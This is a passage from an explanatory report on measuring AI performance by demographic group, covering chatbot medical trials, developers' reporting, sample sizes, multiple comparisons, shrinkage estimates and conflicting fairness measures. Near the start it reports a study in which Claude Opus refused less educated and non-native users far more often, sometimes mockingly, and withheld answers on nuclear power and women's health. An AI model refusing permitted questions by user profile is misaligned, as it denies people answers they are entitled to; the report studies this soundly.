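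Bean and colleagues compared these results with scores from standard tests that do not involve real people, and found that good scores did not predict good results with real users. One such test uses a second language model to play the patient. A simulated patient is likely to describe its symptoms clearly, stay on the subject and recognise the right diagnosis when it appears, so it tends not to make the mistakes that caused problems in the trial. A developer could program it to be vague, but would first have to observe real people to learn what they leave out.

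The main results are averages over all participants, so they show a gap between benchmarks and users in general, but not differences between groups. The headache example suggests how such differences could arise. Someone who plays down pain or writes in a second language may be less likely to use the phrase that triggers the right advice. If software transcribes users' speech for the chatbot, the higher error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found for Black speakers could have the same effect.

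The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models recognised almost every condition when they had a full description. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people describe their own symptoms differently. ChatGPT was answering more than 40 million healthcare questions a day by early 2026, according to Science News, so a trial with current models would be worth paying for.

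### Worse answers for some users

A chatbot can also give two people different answers to the same question based on information about them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and some about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. They also asked the questions without a biography as a baseline.

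On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The gaps were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were also non-native speakers.

The models differed more in how often they refused to answer:

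| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

When Claude Opus refused to answer less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking about 44% of the time, and it sometimes imitated broken English. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and women's health, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. A test that counts only false statements would not detect these refusals.

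Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the human ratings used in training may partly explain the rise in refusals. If raters reward a model for not misleading people, it may learn to refuse anyone who seems unlikely to understand the answer. They did not test this explanation. The other two models showed no such rise, so the problem is not inevitable in language models.

Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, and the experiment's invented biographies were stereotypes that probably exaggerated the effect. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can collect the same information gradually. The three models are also more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even on a tight schedule, a developer could repeat the experiment on each new version within a day, because it needs only existing questions and a few paragraphs of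 text.

Some models now have only small performance gaps between languages, at least on certain tasks. The model Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned lost its ability in Lithuanian, but before pruning, its reading scores in Lithuanian and English were probably only a few points apart.

### How often developers publish results by group

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check any of this. Reuel and colleagues scored release reports from 0 to 3, giving at least 2 to those with concrete results on performance gaps. Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of models gives 0.61 for 2023, 0.74 for 2024 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of 2025. At most about a third of the 2025 reports can have contained concrete results by group, since each of those added at least 2 points to the total. At least about a third must have scored zero.

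The scores also vary between developers. This table compares the average score for performance gaps with the score for sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence:

| Developer | Performance gaps | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Mistral | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Google | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Meta | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.20 |

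Most of these companies gave more detail about sensitive content. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies worry about their reputations, which toxic output threatens more than performance gaps do. A screenshot can easily show a chatbot's racist reply, but not that it gives a slightly worse answer to a poorly educated user.

Reuel and colleagues scored reporting on bias and stereotypes separately, and the average fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. One developer said that, "given the current political climate", bias is "something we downplay". Meta gave detailed results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. These companies had already shown that they could run such tests, so lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the decline.

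Outside researchers publish more, and their reports averaged 2.64 for detail across the study's seven subjects, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the study found the outside reports by searching for these subjects, while a developer that wrote nothing about a subject scored zero. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, especially American ones, and most can begin only after a model is released. By the time they publish, millions of people may have used the model, and the developer may have replaced it.

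## How to measure performance group by group

Splitting results by group is quick once the test items have group labels, but knowing whether the differences mean anything is harder. Barocas and colleagues describe the decisions involved in a disaggregated evaluation, several of which can change its conclusion. Suppose a company plans to sell dictation software to hospitals and wants to know whether it works equally well for all the staff who will use it.

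### Planning the test

The team first decides whether to check for a performance gap or look for the cause of a known one. It also chooses between a confirmatory and an exploratory test. A confirmatory test starts with a specific claim, such as that the software makes more mistakes for nurses from Nigeria than for nurses from Britain, and has to account for everything else that might affect the result. An exploratory test searches many groups for possible gaps, which the team then needs new data to confirm. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

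The company can test the system before release and examine each part of the software. Outside researchers may be more credible and may think of groups that the company overlooked. But they can usually see only the system's inputs and outputs, and they have to wait for the release unless the company gives them early access.

The team also decides whether to test the whole system or one part. Dictation software might have one component that detects speech and another that transcribes it. If the team tests only with recordings in which the first component detected speech, it will miss people whose voices that component fails to detect. A test on a working ward would also show whether nurses notice and correct the mistakes, but it costs more than a test in an office.

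Next, the team should choose the groups, ideally together with the people affected. It then has to account for other influences on the error rate, such as background noise. Recording everyone in a quiet room removes differences in noise, but the team then can't tell whether noise causes more errors for some accents than for others. Recording every group in both quiet and noisy rooms would reveal this, but would require twice as many recordings. In its 2019 face recognition tests, NIST found more missed matches for Asian people, but the time between each pair of photographs also differed between groups and may have caused the gap.

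Barocas and colleagues compare four sources of test data:

| Source | Time and cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quicker and cheaper than building a new one | Often has few people from small groups and no group labels |
| Data from the web | Slower than reusing a dataset; cost varies | The people in it have rarely agreed to this use |
| Records of the system in use | Usually slower than reusing a dataset; cost varies | Small groups remain small |
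| New data from participants | By far the slowest and most expensive | Places a burden on the people asked |

The choice of measure can decide whether a group seems well served. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for men with a high body mass index, but the software found only about 10% of the cases it should have found in this group, an estimate with a wide margin of error. The published figures imply that about 7% of the men were such cases, so the software could miss nearly all of them and still be right most of the time. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) finds that different measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same system.

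Even after choosing a measure, the team has to decide how to present the results. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap is 9 percentage points, but a non-binary person is ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Accuracies of 99% and 90% describe the same results but make the groups look much more alike. Reporting both error rates lets readers work out the difference and the ratio.

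Finally, the team decides how much to publish. The newsroom ProPublica released its data and code when it tested COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and many researchers have since re-examined ProPublica's conclusions. But companies may fear that publishing will help competitors, and others could use a public dataset to build harmful systems.

### How many people to test

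Finding no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system's true error rate for a group is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in a test of $n$ people from that group is still about 5% when $p$ equals $3/n$. A team that tests 30 people and sees no errors therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 10%. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 0.8%.

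Comparing two groups takes more people. Select Statistics gives a standard formula for the number needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' true error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last column below assumes twelve intersectional groups, such as two genders in each of six ethnic groups.

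| True error rates | People per group | Twelve groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 37 | 440 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 5,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 28,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 280,000 |

A team can therefore find a very large gap with a few dozen people from each group, though the formula is only approximate for samples this small. A team with access to a few hundred suitable people can hardly blame lack of time for missing a 19-point gap. Missing a one-point gap is more understandable, though such a gap could affect many people once the system has millions of users.

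### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose ten groups of 400 people take a test, and the system's true error rate is 5% for every group. The measured rates will still differ because each group contains a different sample of people. The standard error, which measures the typical size of these chance differences, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} = 0.0109$$

or 1.09 percentage points. To find the expected gap between the best and worst of ten groups, the team multiplies this by a constant that Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines as the expected range of several normally distributed results. The constant for ten results is 3.078, according to O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants*. The expected gap is therefore 3.4 points.

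This system serves every group equally well, but a typical report on it would show an error rate of about 3.3% for the best group and 6.7% for the worst. A reader might conclude that the system was twice as bad for one group as for another. Even with 2,300 people in each group, the expected gap between best and worst would be 1.4 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst results. In their simulations, all six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as they split the same number of people into more groups. A team that compared 40 languages and 15 age groups could therefore wrongly conclude that language mattered more.

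For one of these summaries, the variance, there is a simple correction:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{measured variance} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

If the ten groups' error rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured variance would be 4. Subtracting 1.09 squared leaves 2.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so most of the variation would be real.

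Lum and colleagues applied a version of this correction to software that used 1994 US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Before the correction, the share of high earners the software correctly identified seemed to differ by race and by age, but afterward the researchers couldn't rule out that the shares were equal. This doesn't show that the software was equally good for everyone, because the smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test.

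### Margins of error and multiple comparisons

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each group's result is. If the system makes 20 errors on 400 people, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails for small groups and rare errors. If the system makes no errors on 20 people, that formula gives 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook approach for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

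Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a team checks twelve groups against a fixed standard and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if every group meets the standard. This assumes that the groups' results are independent.

The Bonferroni correction, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With twelve groups, the threshold for each becomes 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. But a stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect. To tell an error rate of 1% from 2% with the same power as before, the team would need about 4,000 people in each group instead of 2,300.

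A less strict approach is to limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends the widely used Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The team calculates a p-value for each group, which measures how surprising its result would be if there were no gap, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. With twelve groups and a 10% limit, the team compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.83%, the second with 1.67%, and so on. It then finds the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags that group and every group before it in the ranking.

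In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) used a 10% limit to check COMPAS on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. To certify that a group is well served, they use stricter bounds that hold for all groups at once, because wrongly declaring a system fair does more harm than a false alarm.

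In a speech recognition study, Veliche and colleagues made 32 comparisons between groups on Fair-Speech and reported a 95% interval for each. If there were no real differences, about 1.6 of the intervals would be expected to show one by chance. Sixteen did, so most of those differences are probably real.

### Many recordings of one person

All these calculations assume independent cases, and repeated recordings of one person are not independent, which is why the pruning results on Fair-Speech were less certain than they looked. A company that records 50 nurses 46 times each has far fewer than the 2,300 independent cases it needs.

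Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases like this:

$$\text{independent cases} = \frac{\text{recordings}}{1 + (\text{recordings per person} - 1) \times \text{correlation}}$$

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are to each other. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 means they are identical. If the correlation is 0.2, the 2,300 recordings provide only as much information as 230 independent cases. If it is 1, they provide as much as 50.

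*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) showed that ignoring this can change a study's conclusion. It compared the word error rates (WERs) of men and women on two standard test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test set | Speakers | Recordings treated as independent | Allowing for differences between speakers |
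|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Test-Other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

An analysis that treats the recordings as independent suggests that the same kind of system is significantly better for men on one test set and for women on the other. A second analysis, which estimates an individual effect for each speaker, shows no significant difference on either set. The ratios barely change, but the intervals are much wider because there are so few speakers.

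Liu and colleagues also simulated groups with equal true error rates. With 100 speakers per group, 50 recordings per speaker and large differences between speakers, the simpler method found a significant gap in 42.6% of trials, when it should have done so in about 5%. Accounting for differences between speakers reduced the figure to 5.2%.

Face matching has the same problem on a larger scale because each photograph appears in many comparisons. Five photographs of each of 50 people allow 30,625 comparisons between different people, but still only 50 people are being compared. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate systems on a dataset of this size. Three of the six methods they used for calculating confidence intervals could have led a researcher to conclude that one system was worse. They recommend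 Wilson's method, adjusted for repeated use of the same people.

### Recruiting more people from small groups

A random sample of users would have to include 230,000 people to get 2,300 from a group that makes up 1% of them. Recruiting directly from that group is far cheaper. This overrepresents the group in the sample and skews the overall error rate, but the team can correct for that by weighting each group's error rate by its real share of users.

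Oversampling works because the team still selects people at random within each group. Choosing cases because the system did badly on them biases the estimates if the sample is then analysed as if it were random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) demonstrated this with people's ratings of chatbot replies. When replies that users had rejected were made about twice as likely to enter the sample, the estimates were biased, and collecting more ratings did not reduce the bias. A company that measures performance from complaints has the same problem, and it will also miss groups whose members rarely complain.

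### Borrowing strength across groups

Some groups remain small however hard a team recruits. If the team tests only 25 people from a group, it could report the system's error rate for those 25, which might be far off by chance, or assume that the group has the same error rate as everyone else, which would hide any difference the test was meant to find. Statisticians use a compromise called borrowing strength, which moves each group's result towards a prediction based on the other groups, and moves small groups' results furthest.

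Suppose the average error rate is 8%, and true rates typically differ from it by 3 points. Two groups each have a measured rate of 20%. For a group of 25 people, the standard error is about 5.4 points, and the group's own result gets this weight:

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 5.4^2} \approx 0.23$$

The estimate is 23% of the way from 8% to 20%, or about 10.8%. The same calculation gives 19.6% for a group of 2,500, because the measured result is much more reliable.

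In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this for intersectional groups. Their method treats a group's error rate as a sum of effects. For women over 65, these are an effect shared by everyone, one for women, one for people over 65, and one for the combination. If the software does badly for women in general and for older people in general, the method predicts that it will do badly for older women, even if the test includes only a few.

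SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate to set how much each kind of effect counts. This formula estimates the likely error in a set of results without requiring the true answers. SureMap selects the settings with the lowest estimated error, which avoids setting aside part of an already small dataset to choose them.

Customers of the same developer can also combine their evidence, and they need to share only each group's average result, its size and an estimate of how much individual results vary. A hospital could contribute without sending anyone's recordings, although the average for a group with one member would reveal that person's result.

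Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with results from the full datasets. On US census records divided by state, combining data across states typically halved the error compared with using each group's own average, but increased it in two of the fifty places. They also divided speech recordings into 20 sets by subject matter, and the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. On a single speech dataset, SureMap did about as well as an older method.

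The largest gains were for small groups. But the researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 samples in the full data because they couldn't reliably determine the true performance for those groups. The tests therefore don't show how well SureMap works for the rarest groups.

SureMap assumes that each group's average is roughly normally distributed and that individual results vary equally in every group. The second assumption is doubtful when error rates differ a lot between groups, because the variance of a yes-or-no result is about 16 times as large at an error rate of 20% as at 1%. SureMap also lost its advantage over earlier methods when a few individual errors were extremely large.

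The greatest danger for a release decision is that borrowing strength makes groups look more alike than they are. If the group of 25 had a true error rate of 20%, its estimate of 10.8% would still pass a limit of 15%. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can make a system look fairer than it is, and urge teams to examine confidence intervals too. This is another reason to apply a release limit to the upper end of each interval.

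Newer methods add information from outside the test. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from 932 of 9,324 questions, using records of how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. The typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9. Most of the gain came from the earlier records and the way related tasks were grouped, while borrowing information from other task types contributed little by itself. The study covered types of task rather than groups of people, for whom such records may not exist.

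### Group labels and the burden on people

All of these methods require a team to know who belongs to which group. The team can use official records, ask people, or guess from appearance or voice. Official records may not match how people see themselves, particularly their gender. Guessing can be inaccurate, and some people object to having a stranger or a machine assign them a race.

Inaccurate group labels also tend to hide gaps. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 20%, and the team puts a random 10% of each in the wrong group. The team will measure error rates of 6.5% and 18.5%, so the gap will appear to be 12 points instead of 15.

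Grouping people by observable features, such as vocal pitch or the skin type that *Gender Shades* used, avoids some disputes over racial categories. But it doesn't show whether the system fails people who already face racial discrimination, and somebody still has to decide where to divide the categories.

A list of people's race, disability or gender identity can do harm if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. Some people may not want their group tested at all, even if the test would help it. Barocas and colleagues point out that this raises the question of who gets to decide whether to test.

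Fair-Speech deals with several of these problems. Its speakers were paid, reported their own personal details, and agreed to the use of those details and their recordings in research. Users of the dataset must agree not to build software that predicts those details. However, Veliche and colleagues left out non-binary speakers and people over 65 because there were too few of them. This avoids publishing unreliable figures, but it also means there are no figures for either group.

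Consent and payment don't remove the burden on small groups. To test equal numbers from each group, a company must ask a far larger share of a small group than of a large one to take part, and other companies may be asking the same people. Taking part can also be difficult. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the samples that might have improved systems for people like them. If companies shared one well-run test set, people would receive fewer requests, but developers might tune their systems to it.

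### What testing costs in time

The table below gives rough estimates for the hospital dictation software. The company records one minute of speech from each of 5,200 people in twelve groups and checks whether the transcript contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong drug name. This sample is large enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

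| Step | First test | Each later release |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the purpose, groups and measures | 2 to 4 weeks | A short review |
| Recruit and record people, with consent and group labels | 2 to 4 months | None, unless the users or uses change |
| Write accurate transcripts for comparison | About 4 weeks | None |
| Run the software on the recordings | Hours | Hours |
| Find serious mistakes and calculate results by group | Several days, including writing the code | Under an hour |
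| Decide what to do about a gap | Days | Days, if a result exceeds the limit |

The transcription estimate assumes that two people transcribe each of the 87 hours of audio, that each hour takes five hours to transcribe, and that five people work full-time. Veliche and colleagues did more, using outside transcribers on each recording until three versions agreed and having the company's own language specialists settle the 10% where they did not. Having speakers read from a script would avoid most of this work, but people pause and pronounce names less naturally when they read.

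The first test would therefore take roughly four to six months, longer than any planning period that Ahlawat and colleagues found among product teams. Later tests would add about a day if they found no new problem. A company could avoid most of the initial delay by recruiting people while its engineers were still building the product.

Chatbots cost more to retest because each version writes new answers. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person may have to judge whether medical advice is safe. At two minutes each, 5,200 answers would take 173 hours, or most of a working week for five people. Kawano and colleagues also cite a cost of $9,337 to run one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks.

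Companies can save time by having a language model judge the answers or play the user. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes evidence that language models simulate speakers of African American English and Indian English less realistically than speakers of standard American English, and that AI judges make different errors for different dialects. An automated test could therefore show a gap between groups that doesn't exist, or miss a real one.

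A partial solution is to have people grade a random sample of answers from every group and use the differences between their grades and the AI judge's to correct the judge's scores. Grading 10% of the 5,200 answers would take about 17 hours, which fits into almost any release schedule. But that is only about 43 answers per group, so the corrected scores might reveal only the largest gaps between groups.

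## What a difference between groups does and does not show

A team that has tested enough people can be confident that a performance gap is real, but it may not know the cause. The model may be poor at its task for one group, or the task may be harder for that group. Equal results can mislead too, because a test can contain the same mistakes as the system.

### A score that means the same in both groups

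Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients will need emergency care within a year. Every patient gets a score of 0.2 or 0.6, and the software flags those who score 0.6. The score is calibrated in both groups being compared, meaning that in each group, 60% of patients who score 0.6 go on to need emergency care, as do 20% of those who score 0.2.

Half of group A scores 0.6, but only a fifth of group B does. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

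| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed emergency care | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, did not need it | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, needed emergency care | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged, did not need it | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 33% (200 of 600) | 11% (80 of 720) |
| True positive rate | 75% (300 of 400) | 43% (120 of 280) |

The true positive rate is the share of patients needing emergency care whom the software flagged. Both rates differ widely between the groups, although a score of 0.6 means the same thing in each. The base rate, the share of people who need emergency care, is 40% in group A and 28% in group B.

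Which group is worse off depends on what happens to people after the software flags them. If flagged patients get extra help, group B is worse off, because the software misses 57% of the group B patients who need emergency care and only 25% of those in group A. If the same numbers came from software that predicts reoffending, and a flag meant 90 days in jail, group A would be worse off. Its members who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 30 days in jail, compared with 10 days in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves the general rule that the difference in average penalty equals the extra penalty for being flagged multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

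### Why the measures of fairness conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica tested. In Broward County, Florida, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate Black defendants as high risk as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants whom the software rated as high risk went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova explains how with a formula:

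$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, $p$ is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. In the hospital example, PPV is 60% in both groups. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

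Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who turn out positive is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

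A line of algebra shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of people who turn out negative and $y$ the average for those who turn out positive. Then

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{so} \quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of $p$ only when $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, which is perfect prediction. Coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

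*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a developer can avoid part of the conflict by keeping the scores calibrated and separately adjusting the yes-or-no decisions so that error rates are equal across groups. The hospital could do this by flagging a random two-thirds of group A's patients who score 0.6, along with everyone in group B who scores 0.6 and a random eighth of those who score 0.2. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 22% and a true positive rate of 50%. But the hospital would find only 340 of the patients who need emergency care instead of 420, and it would flag 100 low-risk patients from group B while leaving out 167 high-risk patients from group A.

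Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equalising error rates for this reason. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and supposed that the best policy was to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The best policy that equalised false positive rates would instead have set the threshold at 17% for one race and 31% for the other. Courts would then have detained some people while releasing others with a higher risk.

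They also show that a high false positive rate need not mean the software has worse information about a group. Their model was about equally good at ranking Black and white defendants by risk. When they deliberately made its predictions worse for Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once those predictions were barely better than guessing.

Calibration can also hide discrimination. If the hospital ignored what it knew about individual patients in group B and gave them all a score of 0.28, the score would still be calibrated, because 28% of them need emergency care. But nobody in group B would reach 0.6, and the 120 patients whom the old score correctly flagged would get no help. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which a bank judges borrowers by neighbourhood and turns away creditworthy people in poor areas.

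They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. This is reasonable if the prediction measures the right thing and everyone agrees on how to act on it. But an accurate score can still perpetuate an existing injustice, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The hospital can use statistics to see how each policy would harm each group, but it still has to decide which harms are acceptable.

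### How the data arose

The hospital example takes different base rates as given. To interpret a real gap, a team also needs to know why the groups' data differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl and colleagues, uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The information that the model receives may be a cause of what it predicts, as when smoking leads to disease, or an effect, as when disease leaves a shadow on an X-ray.

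The team then considers how the groups could differ. Pfohl and colleagues begin with four simple cases:

| Case | What differs between the groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the measured risk factors are | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally dangerous for both |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same measured factors | Women reoffend less often than men with similar records |
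| Label shift | How common the disease is | One group has more disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks | Both groups have the same amount of disease but different symptoms |

In all four cases, the best possible model can perform unequally across groups, even with unlimited, representative data. If poverty or poor housing makes one group sicker, representative data will include that difference, and a good model will reflect it. Equal performance is therefore a poor test of whether a team has done its job. This argument depends on the assumptions that the dataset records outcomes correctly and that predicting them accurately serves everyone's interests.

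The cases call for different fixes. In all but covariate shift, a model can generally predict better if its inputs include each person's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS. Among defendants who scored seven, over 60% of men reoffended but fewer than half of women did, so a judge who interpreted the score the same way for both would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

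### Accounting for a gap with tests and weights

A team can check some of these explanations with a conditional independence test. For example, it can compare people with the same measured risk factors and check whether their group still helps predict the outcome. If it does, the groups differ in more than those risk factors. A second test compares people from different groups who have the same score. The hospital's software passes because, in both groups, 60% of patients who score 0.6 need emergency care. It would also pass if it gave everyone in group B a score of 0.28, so passing is not enough to show that a model is fair.

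Weighted estimates measure how much of a gap in error rates a particular difference between groups, such as where they make their recordings, can account for. Suppose dictation software makes a serious mistake in 5% of recordings from quiet rooms and 20% of recordings from noisy ones, whoever is speaking. Nurses in group A make 80% of their recordings in quiet rooms, and nurses in group B make 40%. The overall error rates are then 8% for group A and 14% for group B, and the difference in rooms accounts for the whole gap.

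The team weights the results for all nurses so that the share of noisy recordings matches group B's. The weighted error rate is 14%, the same as group B's actual rate, so noise accounts for the whole gap. If group B's actual rate were higher than the weighted rate, something else would be adding to its errors.

This method works only if the team recorded the noise level and the two groups used some of the same kinds of room. If group A worked only in quiet rooms and group B only in noisy ones, the team could not separate the effect of noise from the effect of accent. The team also needs knowledge from outside the data to choose what to adjust for.

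Even a correct adjustment can hide a poorly trained model. The software may make errors in noisy rooms because its developer trained it on few noisy recordings. The weighted estimate would still account for the whole gap, although better training could have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can't reliably separate a poorly trained model's errors from those the best possible model would make.

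They tried the method on US census survey records from California. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in age, education, occupation and other measured factors accounted for much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted whether people had public health insurance, these factors generally did not account for the gaps, and using people's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Each task took about 14 hours of computing, so a tight schedule is a weak reason to skip the analysis if a team already has the data.

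These methods cannot prove that a causal diagram is right. Several diagrams can produce the same dataset, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Choosing among the diagrams takes experiments or expert knowledge. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) likewise argues that measures of association can detect a disparity but cannot reveal its mechanism, however much data a team collects.

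### When the data leave people out

The discussion so far applies to data that represent the population accurately. If some people are less likely to enter a dataset, the effect depends on the reason. A model can still learn the right risks if entry depends only on things it takes into account, such as age. The danger is greater when entry depends on the outcome, and greatest when it depends on both the outcome and the group.

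Suppose 60% of people with certain symptoms have a disease, in both group A and group B. A dataset includes 80% of the people without the disease in each group. It includes half of the sick people in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, because many of them never get an appointment. Pfohl and colleagues used these inclusion rates in one of their simulations. In the dataset, 48% of the people with these symptoms in group A have the disease, compared with 32% in group B.

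A model trained on this dataset will learn those two figures, and a test on more data from the same source will produce the same figures. The model will look well calibrated while underestimating the risk for everyone, and for group B most of all. The team cannot find the error by analyzing the dataset alone. It also has to know or assume how people came to be in the data, which it could investigate by comparing its records with a survey that also reached people who never saw a doctor.

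This problem arises in a dispute over software that reads chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that models wrongly labelled patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients, and wrongly labelled them as ill less often. The study concluded that the models were selectively missing disease in these groups, because random noise would have raised both kinds of error.

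Two published responses argued that the explanation was less certain. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) pointed to how the data arose. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) pointed to other differences between the groups.

The hospital example supports the critics on one point, because group A has more false positives and fewer missed cases than group B even though the score is calibrated and there is no selective failure. This pattern can therefore be evidence against random noise, but it cannot rule out a difference in base rates. The patients whom the models wrongly declared healthy could still miss out on treatment, whatever the cause.

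### When the recorded answer is wrong

A test can also show no difference between groups when one is being harmed, if the recorded outcome is wrong for that group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnose all 100 in group A but only 60 in group B. A model trained on the diagnoses finds 80 of the sick people in group A and 48 in group B, all of whom doctors had diagnosed. Measured against the diagnoses, the model finds 80% of cases in both groups, but it finds only 48% of the people in group B who have the disease.

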